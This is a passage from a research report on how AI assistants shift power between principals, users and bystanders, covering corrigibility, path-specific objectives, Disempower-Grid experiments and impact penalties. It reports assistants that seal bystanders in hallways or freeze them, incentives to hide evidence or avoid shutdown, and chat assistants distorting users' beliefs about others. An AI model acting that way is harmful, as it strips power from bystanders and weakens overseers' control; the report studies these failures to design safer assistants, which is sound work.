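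The training examples that Potham and Harms suggest show how narrow this kind of power is. In one, the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the AI donates the usable cans to a food bank. They label this a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's power. In another, the principal asks for drawings of cats. The AI should draw them because being obeyed makes the principal more able to correct the AI, even though having the drawings doesn't. People would have no power over an AI that always delivered what they wanted regardless of what they said.

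This definition reduces the differences between candidates. Bob's money and allies no longer count, and he and Alice could both have a working shutdown button. Some differences remain because the AI is also supposed to increase the principal's ability to *understand* it. If the role can change hands, an engineer who follows its explanations would score higher than a director who doesn't. Potham and Harms would also have institutions select principals for ability, through certification programs that test technical competence, ethical grounding and decision-making. There are good reasons for this when the AI is dangerous, but it would openly give control to more capable people.

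Potham and Harms do not say how the AI should decide who its principal is when that is in dispute. They plan to compare several ways of storing what the AI knows about its principal, including a written description, the conversation history and changes to the model's weights, but none of these includes a rule for who should take over as principal. The choice does affect how easily a new principal can take over, since a description is simpler to replace than a retrained model.

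An AI that accepts every modification will switch to serving Bob if Alice tells it to. It will also keep serving Alice after she loses her post, if she tells it to. Potham and Harms call for some technical limits that no principal can override, which might cover the second case. They list disputes over authority among the situations to test and leave systems with several principals to later research.

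Nobody yet has good evidence about how such an AI would behave. In an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, had followed the proposal. One suggested training method requires a formula for corrigibility. An early formula turned out to reward an AI for ruining outcomes that most people care about, and its author withdrew it.

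### Scoring along the succession that would have happened anyway

The role-following objective gives the assistant a reason to interfere in the choice of director, because a new director changes its score. A designer could remove that reason by scoring the assistant as if the succession had happened without its influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed a general method of this kind in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They did not apply it to the choice of a principal, so applying it to Alice and Bob is this report's inference.

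Their method is for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are one example. An ordinary AI chooses an action *a* to maximize

U(a, Z_a)

where U is the total reward and Z_a is how the delicate part develops after that action. A path-specific objective replaces this with

U(a, Z_d)

where Z_d is how the delicate part would have developed after a default action *d*. The AI still gets credit for every other effect of *a*, but it gains nothing by changing Z.

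Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific robot evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it expects to gain nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person is in the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short way.

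For Alice's agency, the delicate part is who holds the post. Suppose that without interference Alice would leave at step 5 and Bob would follow, which gives a role-following score of 29.4. The assistant has to evaluate a plan to install Bob now as if Alice would still serve until step 5, so the plan scores 29.4 instead of 36. Keeping Alice on indefinitely also scores 29.4. Since interfering takes effort and doesn't raise the score, the assistant has no reason to do it.

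Fixing only the list of names would not have the same effect. Suppose the assistant counts Alice's power until step 5 and Bob's from step 6, but uses the power they really have. The expected succession still scores 29.4. Installing Bob early scores 23.3, because Alice loses power while hers is still being counted. Keeping Alice on scores 24.1, because Bob has only 3 bits outside the post when his power is counted. This assistant would defend the expected succession, which could be useful, but it would also have a reason to hide evidence of misconduct that would force Alice to resign. The full path-specific objective gives it no such reason, because it evaluates both hiding and revealing the evidence as if Alice will stay until step 5.

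The designer also has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to do this, which would work as follows for the agency:

| Type of default | Succession used for scoring | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What a simulation predicts if the assistant follows a trusted policy, such as doing nothing | Someone has to simulate the agency's politics |
| State baseline | What a known rule predicts, such as a term limit followed by an election | Real events may not follow the rule |
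| Fixed state | Alice stays for good | The assistant saves nothing for her successor |

Doing nothing isn't always neutral. If the agency relies on the assistant to keep its membership records or pass on messages, the assistant's inaction could determine who wins the next vote. The agency might also replace an idle assistant with another that could influence the succession.

A succession can also be unlawful even if the assistant did not influence it. If a rival is about to seize Alice's post by force, the seizure would happen if the assistant did nothing, so the objective gives the assistant no reason to prevent it. Once the rival is in charge, a role-following assistant serves the rival, just as the robot uses the short way once the person is in the river. A designer who wants the assistant to serve only lawful directors has to include a definition of lawful succession.

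It is also hard to check whether the assistant assumes the right default, because nobody can observe both what happened after it acted and what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify the quantities their method needs, except for effects over a single step. Designers would have to rely on a simulation or on further assumptions. An assistant that wrongly believed Bob was about to take over anyway would plan for him and neglect Alice, though it would have no reason to make that belief come true.

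The most serious problem is that removing the incentive does not remove the effect. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They tested the method in a simulated service that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific scoring slowed but did not stop the change in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even completely random recommendations caused some change.

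The post of director is probably unstable in this sense. The assistant earns its score by making Alice more powerful while she is director, and a more powerful director is better able to keep the post. She might use the assistant's help to win over the board or outlast her rivals. The assistant's ordinary work could therefore prolong her term, even though it would have no incentive to do so. A designer would need to limit the kinds of power the assistant gives her, for example by excluding influence over appointments.

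Under path-specific scoring, the assistant cannot gain by changing who holds the post, but it can still gain by favoring whichever director will get more out of its help. Suppose it can set up a tool for only one director, and the tool would add 1 bit per step while that person is in office. Setting it up for Alice adds 4.1 to the score, while saving it for Bob adds 5.3 because he will serve longer. Alice would get the tool only if it added at least 1.3 times as much per step for her as for Bob.

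## Checking what happens to people outside the objective

An assistant can take power from someone without gaining anything. If its objective counts only Alice's power, it scores the same whether it moves a crate from her doorway to an empty corner or to her neighbor's doorway. The neighbor is a *bystander*, someone the assistant affects but whose power its objective doesn't count. A tester therefore has to measure the neighbor's power separately and compare it with what it would have been otherwise.

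Yang, Cakmak, Zhang and Kleiman-Weiner built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds, for such tests. In each world, a user and a bystander walk toward goals on a grid with walls and boxes, and an assistant trained to help the user can rearrange the boxes. Each person is rewarded for reaching their own goal, whatever the other does, so the reward rules don't put them in competition.

The work has gone through several versions. The one-page abstract *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reported that raising one person's empowerment can lower another's, and announced extensions that would help one person without harming the other. The November 2025 paper *When Empowerment Disempowers* demonstrated the effect mainly in hand-drawn layouts with a narrow hallway, using assistants that ignore goals. The later revision, *When Assisting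 One Disempowers Another*, uses random layouts, adds a theorem, and also tests an assistant that pursues the user's goal. That assistant harms bystanders more often than those that ignore goals, although the November paper had presented such harm as a danger of leaving goals out.

### When a bystander counts as disempowered

In the revision, an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment with it than under a reference policy, here an assistant that acts at random. In the November paper, a layout counted as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five rounds of training and the last five. An untrained assistant acts more or less at random, so the two comparisons are similar.

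Some of the assistant's actions help the user but harm the bystander, while others benefit the bystander. Under the theorem, the bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant chooses the harmful actions often enough to outweigh the gains from the rest. Suppose one action in five lowers the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits and each of the others raises it by 0.1 bits. The average change per action is −0.1 + 0.08 = −0.02 bits, so the assistant disempowers the bystander. If only one action in ten is harmful, the average is +0.04 bits, a net gain. The theorem does little more than add up these gains and losses, and only experiments can show how often assistants disempower bystanders.

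Averaging also hides losses that are offset by gains elsewhere. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but half of those killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

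Richens and colleagues therefore separate benefit from harm and give harm extra weight:

expected benefit − (1 + λ) · expected harm

With λ = 1, harm counts double. If we treat each action's effect on the bystander as a separate benefit or harm, the assistant that harms the bystander one time in ten scores 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01 instead of +0.04. A bystander test is more informative if it reports gains and losses separately as well as the net change.

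### How often it happens in random layouts

The main experiment used 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid. The program that generated them put boxes around the user, so the user needed help, and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the bystander started with a clear route. Both people followed a fixed rule, taking the shortest available path to their goal. The assistant learned by trial and error in 50-step episodes.

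An assistant with the empowerment objective earned reward for how much control the user had over where they would be three steps later, and it could not see anyone's goal. An assistant with the goal-inference objective earned reward for making the user likely to reach their goal, which it could see and therefore could not guess wrong.

The experiment also varied what the assistant could do. In two settings, it had a body and could move the boxes next to it. In another, it had no body and could move any box. In the last, it could also freeze the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

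| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and move adjacent boxes (two settings) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any box, without a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With 400 layouts, chance alone could shift each rate by about five points, so the differences between the two objectives are small in the first row but not in the others.

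An assistant can leave the bystander with less power than a random assistant would in four ways:

- *It moves a box into the bystander's way.* In one hand-drawn layout, the assistant pushed a box that sealed the bystander in a hallway. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had only stepped aside. It was able to pull the box back later but never did, because that would not have raised its score.
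- *It stands in the way itself.* A narrow hallway has room for only one person or assistant at a time.
- *It freezes the bystander.* In a hand-drawn layout where one freeze lasted four steps, the assistant used it more and more as training went on, although it earned reward only for the user's empowerment.
- *It leaves a trapped bystander where they are.* A random assistant would sometimes shift the right box by accident. A trained one has no reason to, so the bystander ends up with less power than under the reference policy even though the assistant has done nothing to them.

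The gap between 27% and 96% arises in the same layouts with the same abilities. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* concludes that harm depends strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities, not only on the layout. How the two objectives work suggests why they differ so much when the assistant can freeze people. A moving bystander can get in the user's way anywhere on the route to the goal, so an assistant rewarded for the user's arrival nearly always has some reason to hold the bystander still. The empowerment score covers only the next three steps, so the bystander's movements affect it only when the two people are close together.

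The reference policy may also make the empowerment assistant look better in this setting. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which lowers the bystander's power under the reference policy. An assistant that rarely freezes anyone then appears to help the bystander, even if it ignores them.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The November paper tested this on 110 versions of one hand-drawn layout, and the revision keeps the results in an appendix. The versions differed only in the positions of the goal and the key that a person had to pick up before entering the goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them.

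That is 96% of the versions, far above the 27% to 56% that the same objective produced in random layouts. The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in every version, and the layout always had a hallway that the assistant could block. The assistant couldn't see the goals, so moving them gave it little reason to behave differently. In all four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box into place. The 110 versions are therefore closer to one experiment repeated many times than to 110 independent ones. They show that the effect is reliable where the layout allows it, while the random layouts better indicate how common such layouts are.

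In the 106 versions where the bystander had lost power, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. Where empowerment rose, it ended about 2% above the level under a random assistant. An appendix to the November paper reverses the split, reporting that the bystander gained in 51 versions and did not in 55, so "about half" is the safest reading. Either way, the joint objective prevented most of the harm, which the researchers had not expected.

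Across the 106 versions, the user earned significantly less reward with this assistant than with one devoted to them alone, and the bystander earned significantly more. But in the version that the paper examines in detail, both people still had more empowerment and more reward than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the assistant's help. The experiment cannot settle whether that loss is fair, because the answer depends on whether the assistant owes the bystander anything.

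The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do. This is easy with one bystander who moves like the user, but much harder in a busy hospital ward. If the designer uses a plain sum, the assistant will also tend to help whoever gains the most bits.

### Compared with what?

Researchers who study side effects, meaning unwanted changes an AI system causes while doing its task, have proposed several alternatives to the random reference policy. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes comparing the world with its starting state, or with the state it would be in if the system had done nothing. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system as the dividing line between beneficial and detrimental performance. They define this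 line for outcomes that people value, but a tester could also apply it to a bystander's power.

These choices lead to different conclusions. The table below applies the definitions to four simple cases and is not a published result. "Yes" means the test would record harm to the bystander.

| What happens | Random assistant | Assistant does nothing | No assistant | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
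| The assistant pushes a box into the bystander's hallway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant leaves a trapped bystander where they are | Yes | No | No | No |
| The assistant starts in the bystander's hallway and stays there | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The bystander walks into a dead end unaided | No | No | No | Yes |

The starting state is a poor baseline when people move around, because it counts changes the assistant didn't cause against the assistant. Doing nothing is a better baseline but not always a safe one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of a system driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. If an assistant operates a building's elevators, doing nothing strands everyone, so almost any other behavior would look good for the bystanders by comparison, even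 always making them wait for the user.

A tester must also decide whether to run the comparison from the beginning or restart it at every step. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the comparison restarts at every step and looks ahead from there, the robot gets a penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes the door and saves the vase. Similarly, an assistant that blocked a hallway for two steps to free the user and then reopened it would get no credit for reopening it.

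The right comparison depends on the test. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, but a possibly negligent doctor with standard clinical practice. A world without the assistant is the natural comparison for testing whether its existence makes bystanders worse off. An assistant that acts randomly is a convenient comparison in a simulation, but nobody would deploy one. This comparison can detect the assistant's failure to free a trapped bystander, but only because random pushing sometimes frees people. A tester who thinks the assistant has a duty to help bystanders could compare it with a considerate assistant instead.

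The size of the loss also matters, but the Disempower-Grid rates count a layout the same way whether the bystander lost a little power or nearly all of it. Marklund and colleagues similarly note that a robot knocking over a vase is detrimental but hardly a catastrophe. They measure how far an outcome falls from the no-assistant level toward the value of a world arranged without regard to human preferences. A bystander test could report how much of their power the bystander lost, as a fraction, and for how long. One four-step freeze takes up 8% of a 50-step episode, while a box blocking the only exit can stay there for the rest of the episode.

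### Favoring the user is not favoring the capable

Disempower-Grid shows that assistants favor the person they are built to serve. It doesn't show whether they favor the more capable person, because the two people differ only in their role, position and sometimes goal. If researchers swapped the labels "user" and "bystander," the assistant would favor the other person.

The experiment's estimate of power also leaves out skill. Like AvE's estimates, it measures how good a person's position is, regardless of how well they can use it. The program simulates a person's first move, lets everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and calculates how much the person's final position reveals about the first move. On a large open grid, someone who can stay put or step in four directions could steer to any of 25 cells in three steps, which is 4.64 bits. This method gives the same person only about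 0.71 bits, because the two random steps obscure the effect of the first.

The simulated people take another route if a box blocks the shortest one, but they don't learn to avoid the assistant, ask it to move, or complain to the user. Real bystanders would do all three, some better than others. The harm might then fall mostly on people less able to protect themselves, and this experiment could not detect that.

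A test for favoritism toward capable people would need two people who differ in skill and an objective that counts them equally. Researchers could make each layout symmetrical, with one person in each half and the assistant in the middle. One person would always move as intended, and the other would slip in a random direction on a quarter of their moves. The researchers would separately vary how hard each person is to free by putting them behind one box or three. The most informative case would have the skilled person behind three boxes and the less skilled person behind one, because the more capable person would then be harder to help.

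Researchers could train one group of assistants with the Disempower-Grid estimate and another with a score that counts skill, such as goal-attainment power. They would then record whom each assistant frees first and how much power each person ends up with. When both people are equally hard to free, the Disempower-Grid estimate gives the assistant no direct reason to prefer either. A small preference could still appear if the skilled person gets to open ground sooner, where the assistant's help might be worth more.

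If the score counts skill, an assistant that maximizes the sum should show a clear preference for freeing the more reliable person first. As in the fork example, a second branch is worth much more to that person than to someone who slips a quarter of the time. With 400 layouts, researchers could detect a departure of about five percentage points from an even split. Training one assistant in Disempower-Grid takes about three minutes on a single graphics card, so the experiment would need little compute. A further version could let the two people learn, to see whether the skilled person gets better at attracting the assistant's help.

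### What researchers measure in deployed assistants

Most deployed assistants write text or act through software, so they rarely trap bystanders physically. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built on large language models, uses the term *non-user* for someone who is involved with an assistant but does not operate it. The assistant may hold information about them, sense them in a shared space or produce something that reaches them. For example, if an assistant drafts a complaint about a user's colleague, the colleague is a non-user. Two large studies measure how assistants affect human power or agency, but both focus on the user.

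Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition doesn't depend on how many options a person has, so a prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values can be more empowered than a millionaire whom an assistant has misled.

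One language model filtered out conversations that had little to do with the question, and a stronger one rated the rest. The ratings mostly describe the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did afterward. The most common severe rating was for potential for distorted beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations.

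In conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. In some conversations, the assistant called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Some users confronted people they had come to suspect, or sent messages the assistant had written. The study did not measure what happened to those people. Its initial filter also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, and those are probably where a user is most likely to be using the assistant against someone. Sharma and colleagues leave the question of how users disempower one another through AI to future work.

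They also found that the more vulnerable a user seemed, for example because of a crisis or isolation, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them. This suggests that the harm falls more on people who are already struggling. However, the same model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could raise both ratings. The result also concerns users' beliefs and choices rather than the options open to them, so vulnerable users may still have gained options from the assistant's help.

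*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores assistants' replies to simulated users on six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. For each behavior, a language model wrote 500 user messages. Another language model starts each reply at 10 points and deducts points for specific faults. For example, if a student asks for guidance without the answer, a reply that gives the answer loses seven points.

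Across 25 models, average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for not manipulating values. Scores varied widely by developer. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, while xAI's averaged 17.8%. The language model's scores agreed moderately with the average human rating, and better than individual human raters agreed with one another. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5, are more than a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

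Each HumanAgencyBench test consists of one message from one user, and the scores don't compare users of different ability. In the tests of value manipulation, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the imaginary users odd values, such as a strong preference for palindromes, because ordinary political and religious values involve trade-offs between the well-being of different people. An assistant could therefore get full marks for helping a landlord and the landlord's tenant in separate tests, even if its help to one came at the other's expense. Neither HumanAgencyBench nor the study of Claude conversations tracks how assistants change the distribution of power between people.

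## Adding limits, or information about what people want

A designer can protect the neighbor by adding the neighbor's power to the objective. The designer can also keep the assistant working for Alice alone but limit what it may do, or have it pursue its score less single-mindedly. A third approach is to give the assistant information about what people want. Numbers without a source come from worked examples that apply the published formulas.

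### A limit on everyone's total

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham sketch an AI that assists its current principal but may not let the aggregate P decline in the long run. They have not tested it. For each possible action, the AI predicts P at every later moment and converts each predicted value into a penalty, 2^(−ηP), where η is their parameter for inequality over time. It adds up the penalties, giving later ones less weight, and may take the action only if the expected total is no larger than it would be if P stayed at its present level forever.

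With ξ and η both set to 1, each person adds a term of 1/n to the penalty at any moment, where n is their number of reliable options. Suppose the principal and a neighbor have four options each, so their terms sum to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If the AI permanently takes one option from the neighbor and gives the principal two more, the sum is 1/3 + 1/6, which is also 1/2, so the limit permits the transfer. The limit would not permit the AI to leave the neighbor with only two options, because the neighbor's term alone would then be 1/2, and the principal's term stays above zero however many options the principal gains.

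A third person can change that. If this person has only one option, the sum starts at 1.5. Giving them a second option lowers the sum by 1/2, and taking two of the neighbor's four options raises it by only 1/4. The AI may therefore take those two options for the principal's benefit, as long as it also gives the third person a second option.

The limit makes it harder to take from people who have little. Halving someone's options adds 0.25 to the sum if they have four, and about 0.001 if they have 1,024. A principal who needs other people's resources can therefore get them most easily from the powerful. But the rule doesn't stop the principal from becoming the most powerful person.

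The present level of P also changes over time, so if P falls because of an accident or an error in the AI's predictions, the lower level becomes the new standard. A designer could use the starting level instead, but Heitzig and Potham warn that this kind of limit may leave the AI with no permissible action.

### A floor for each person

A designer who wants to block transfers could set a separate limit for each person. Heitzig and Potham don't propose this, but their score for one person's power over a lifetime could serve as the measure. If no one's score may fall below its current level, the AI cannot take away the neighbor's fourth option, however much anyone else would gain.

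The same rule protects people who already have too much. Suppose one employee controls all eight of an office's meeting rooms and a colleague controls none. Moving even one room to the colleague would break the rule. A common minimum, such as four options for everyone, would let the assistant move four rooms. But it would also let the assistant take options from anyone above the minimum and give them to its principal.

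A floor can also depend on what people could do without the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) defines such a floor for preferences instead of power. An algorithm achieves "uplift" if every type of person does better with it, on average, than they would alone. This is stricter than raising the sum of everyone's results, which could increase even if some types did worse. Skilled people have a higher floor because they do better alone. Since uplift is averaged within each type, some individuals could still do worse with the algorithm.

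### Choosing good actions more often instead of always

Heitzig and Potham's robot has no such limits, but it doesn't always choose the action with the highest score. If one action scores d bits more than another, the robot is 2^(βd) times as likely to choose it, where β is a number the designer sets. They want β low enough to account for the risk that a high-scoring action only seems empowering, because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

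Suppose nine actions are each worth 1 bit, and a tenth is worthless but scores 4 bits because of an error in the robot's model of people. A strict maximizer always chooses the tenth. With β = 1, the robot chooses it about 47% of the time, which is much better but still far more than the 10% expected from random choice.

Softening the choice also reduces favoritism. A strict maximizer of the plain sum gave Carla every hour of help, because she gained 1 bit from each and Dan only half a bit. If the assistant instead chooses softly each hour between helping Carla, helping Dan and doing nothing useful, Dan gets some help too. With β = 1, Carla gets 45% of the hours, Dan gets 32%, and the assistant wastes 23%. With β = 5, Carla gets 83% and Dan 15%. Carla still gets more help than Dan at every positive β, and the assistant wastes the most time at the setting where Dan gets the most help.

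Soft choice can even introduce a new bias. If the assistant has five ways to help Ana and one way to help Ben, and all six would give the same benefit, it helps Ana five times in six. The result depends on how finely the designer divides the assistant's actions.

### Weighting the goals people probably have

Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise between empowerment and goal inference. The assistant could multiply each goal's term, C(g)^ζ, by its current estimate of the probability that the person has that goal, instead of counting every possible goal equally. An assistant that learns quickly from what people do would then behave like an ordinary goal-inferring assistant, while one that learns slowly, or soon forgets, would stay close to pure empowerment.

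In the earlier example, the assistant improved the trip to the shop (capability 0.8) instead of the trip to the hospital (0.5). With weights and ζ = 2, it improves the trip to the hospital once it thinks the person is more than 61% likely to want to go there.

Weighting goals this way favors people whose goals are easy to guess. Suppose two people each have eight possible goals and a 0.1 chance of reaching any one of them unaided, and an hour of help makes one goal certain to be reached. Without weights, each person would gain 3.7 bits from the hour. If the assistant knows what the first person wants but has no idea what the second wants, the first person's gain rises to 6.6 bits and the second's stays at 3.7. The assistant then helps the first person first, under both the plain sum and P with ξ = 1. Someone with a common goal or a long record of past behavior would have this advantage.

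Du and colleagues propose a different hybrid but did not build it. When goal inference has left a block on top of the person's goal, the robot could switch to empowerment, which would give it a reason to move the block. But the robot needs a rule for when to switch. If it switches when it is unsure of the goal, it gives quick, specific help to people whose goals it infers correctly and slower, general help to people whose goals it is unsure of. If it is confident but wrong about someone's goal, it doesn't switch, and that person gets neither kind of help.

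Better information about the user does not help a bystander. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, an assistant that could see the user's goal still disempowered bystanders in 96% of layouts.

### Several people with different wishes

If the assistant learns what everyone wants, it has to decide how much each person's wishes count. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended assistance games to a robot that serves several people. The robot might maximize the sum of their rewards or the reward of the person who gets least. Each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

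Adding up people's rewards requires a common scale. In one version of the game, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards from all the options add up to 1. This favors people who want only one thing. Suppose one person likes only option A, and two others would be equally happy with B, C, D or E. Option A gets 1 point from the first person, while B, C, D and E each get a quarter of a point from each of the other two, or half a point in total. The robot chooses A, and two of the three people get nothing. An empowerment score has nearly the opposite bias, since it gives no credit for caring intensely about one option.

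People can also mislead the robot. Suppose it sets a shared thermostat by averaging two people's demonstrations. One demonstrates 18 degrees. The other wants 22 and gets it by demonstrating 26. A later paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), showed that a computer can quickly find the best exaggeration for a common family of learning methods. This gives an advantage to anyone who can do the calculation and knows what the others have demonstrated. In the earlier paper's experiment, honesty was the best strategy against a person with overlapping preferences, but not against one who wanted something different.

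No general method avoids the problem without unacceptable drawbacks. The later paper applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that, for everyone to have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do, the robot must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random among methods of these two kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot learn people's preferences from work that matters to the people doing it. Someone who pretends to prefer a different task then loses some of the reward from their own work. If that reward counts for enough compared with what the robot does later, nobody gains by pretending. In a simple vote with three voters and three alternatives, the share of preferences that give a voter a reason to misreport falls from a third to a ninth when the voter's own work counts as much as what the robot does later. The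 protection is probably weakest against people who can do without some of that reward for the sake of influence.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) found the same conflict in a standard way of training language models, in which people compare pairs of outputs. A single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group, for example by exaggerating a preference about something no one else cares about. But with k people, a method that gives nobody a reason to lie can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total benefit.

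They do better under an extra assumption, roughly that the system can adjust each feature of its behavior independently. Their method estimates each person's preferences, takes the median for each feature, and then allows for uncertainty in the estimates. If three people want 18, 20 and 22 degrees, the median is 20, and the third person can't raise it by asking for 30. But the median ignores how strongly people feel. If one of five residents needs a ramp and the other four would slightly prefer a new carpet, choosing the median would get them the carpet.

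More recent work has not settled how much weight each person should get. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, concludes that the results of combining people's preferences depend strongly on the formula the designer picks. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an AI that serves several principals, some more patient than others, and maximizes the sum of their discounted rewards. That sum favors the more patient principals, since a benefit of 1 per step forever is worth 10 to someone who gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the one before, but only 2 to someone who gives it half. The paper tests how well its algorithm copes with more principals and larger problems, which gives little evidence about how real people would fare.

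### Penalizing the assistant's impact

Another group of methods keeps the assistant's task the same but subtracts a penalty for side effects from its reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced one such method, *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the assistant a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. Before each action, the assistant calculates how much the action would change its ability to achieve each of these goals, compared with doing nothing. It adds up the changes, divides the sum by its total ability to achieve the goals, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts that from its reward.

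The extra goals can be random. In one small grid, five random goals were enough to stop a robot from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out. This works because many goals depend on the same things, so breaking a machine, for example, interferes with everything anyone might use it for.

But the penalty concerns what the *AI* can do. Turner and colleagues want to keep the AI able to pursue the right objective after its designers correct a mistake, so the method mainly serves whoever gets to give the AI its next objective. Other people benefit only where their needs overlap with the AI's abilities. For example, a robot on wheels loses nothing by blocking a staircase, and a robot that can unlock a door at any time loses almost nothing by locking someone in, so the penalty does little to discourage either action.

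The penalty also applies to increases in the AI's abilities. Turner and colleagues did this because an AI that expects to be shut down could otherwise avoid shutdown without a penalty. As a side effect, the robot may receive as large a penalty for opening a passage it can use as for closing one, even if opening it would free a trapped person. This favors people the current arrangement already suits.

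*Relative reachability* penalizes only losses, measured by how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach, on average. Here too, a state counts as reachable if the AI can bring it about. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds that a person can lose control while every state stays reachable. For example, an assistant might start deciding each morning which of two rooms a neighbor may use. The neighbor still ends up in both rooms over time, but their control falls from 1 bit to zero because their own choice no longer matters.

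The baseline can also create bad incentives. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the robot never acted, the robot has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. A robot rewarded for freeing a trapped person could likewise have a reason to trap them again. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive.

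*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) replaces the AI's future abilities with other people's expected future rewards in the AI's objective. In the paper's simulated workshop, an AI that carries a tool all day keeps its own options open but holds up everyone else who needs it. One version of the objective counts only losses in each person's prospects since the start, so one person's gain cannot offset another's loss. The AI's own task reward can still outweigh the loss, so this protection is weaker than a floor.

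They also let the designer give each person a "caring coefficient." One version adds up people's expected rewards, weighted by these coefficients, so a higher coefficient gets someone more consideration. Another version multiplies each person's expected reward by their coefficient and uses only the lowest result. If the rewards are positive, a higher coefficient makes a person look better off, so the AI gives them less consideration.

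A newer method, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adjusts the penalty's strength while the AI runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That limit doesn't determine who suffers those outcomes. If the AI causes harm in one case out of a hundred, it could harm the same person every time.

### Whether the assistant should know what people want

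The best argument for leaving goals out is that an assistant with no view of what people want cannot treat them differently because of it. It doesn't give someone less because their aims are unusual or hard to guess, and nobody gets more by exaggerating what they want. People might still pretend to be less able than they are, since an assistant that maximizes P gives priority to those with little power. But unlike a goal-agnostic assistant, one rewarded for satisfying people's wishes also has an incentive to make those wishes easier to satisfy by changing them.

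Changing goals do not by themselves make inference impossible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to differ in every round. However, it assumes that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence it, whereas real assistants can influence what people want.

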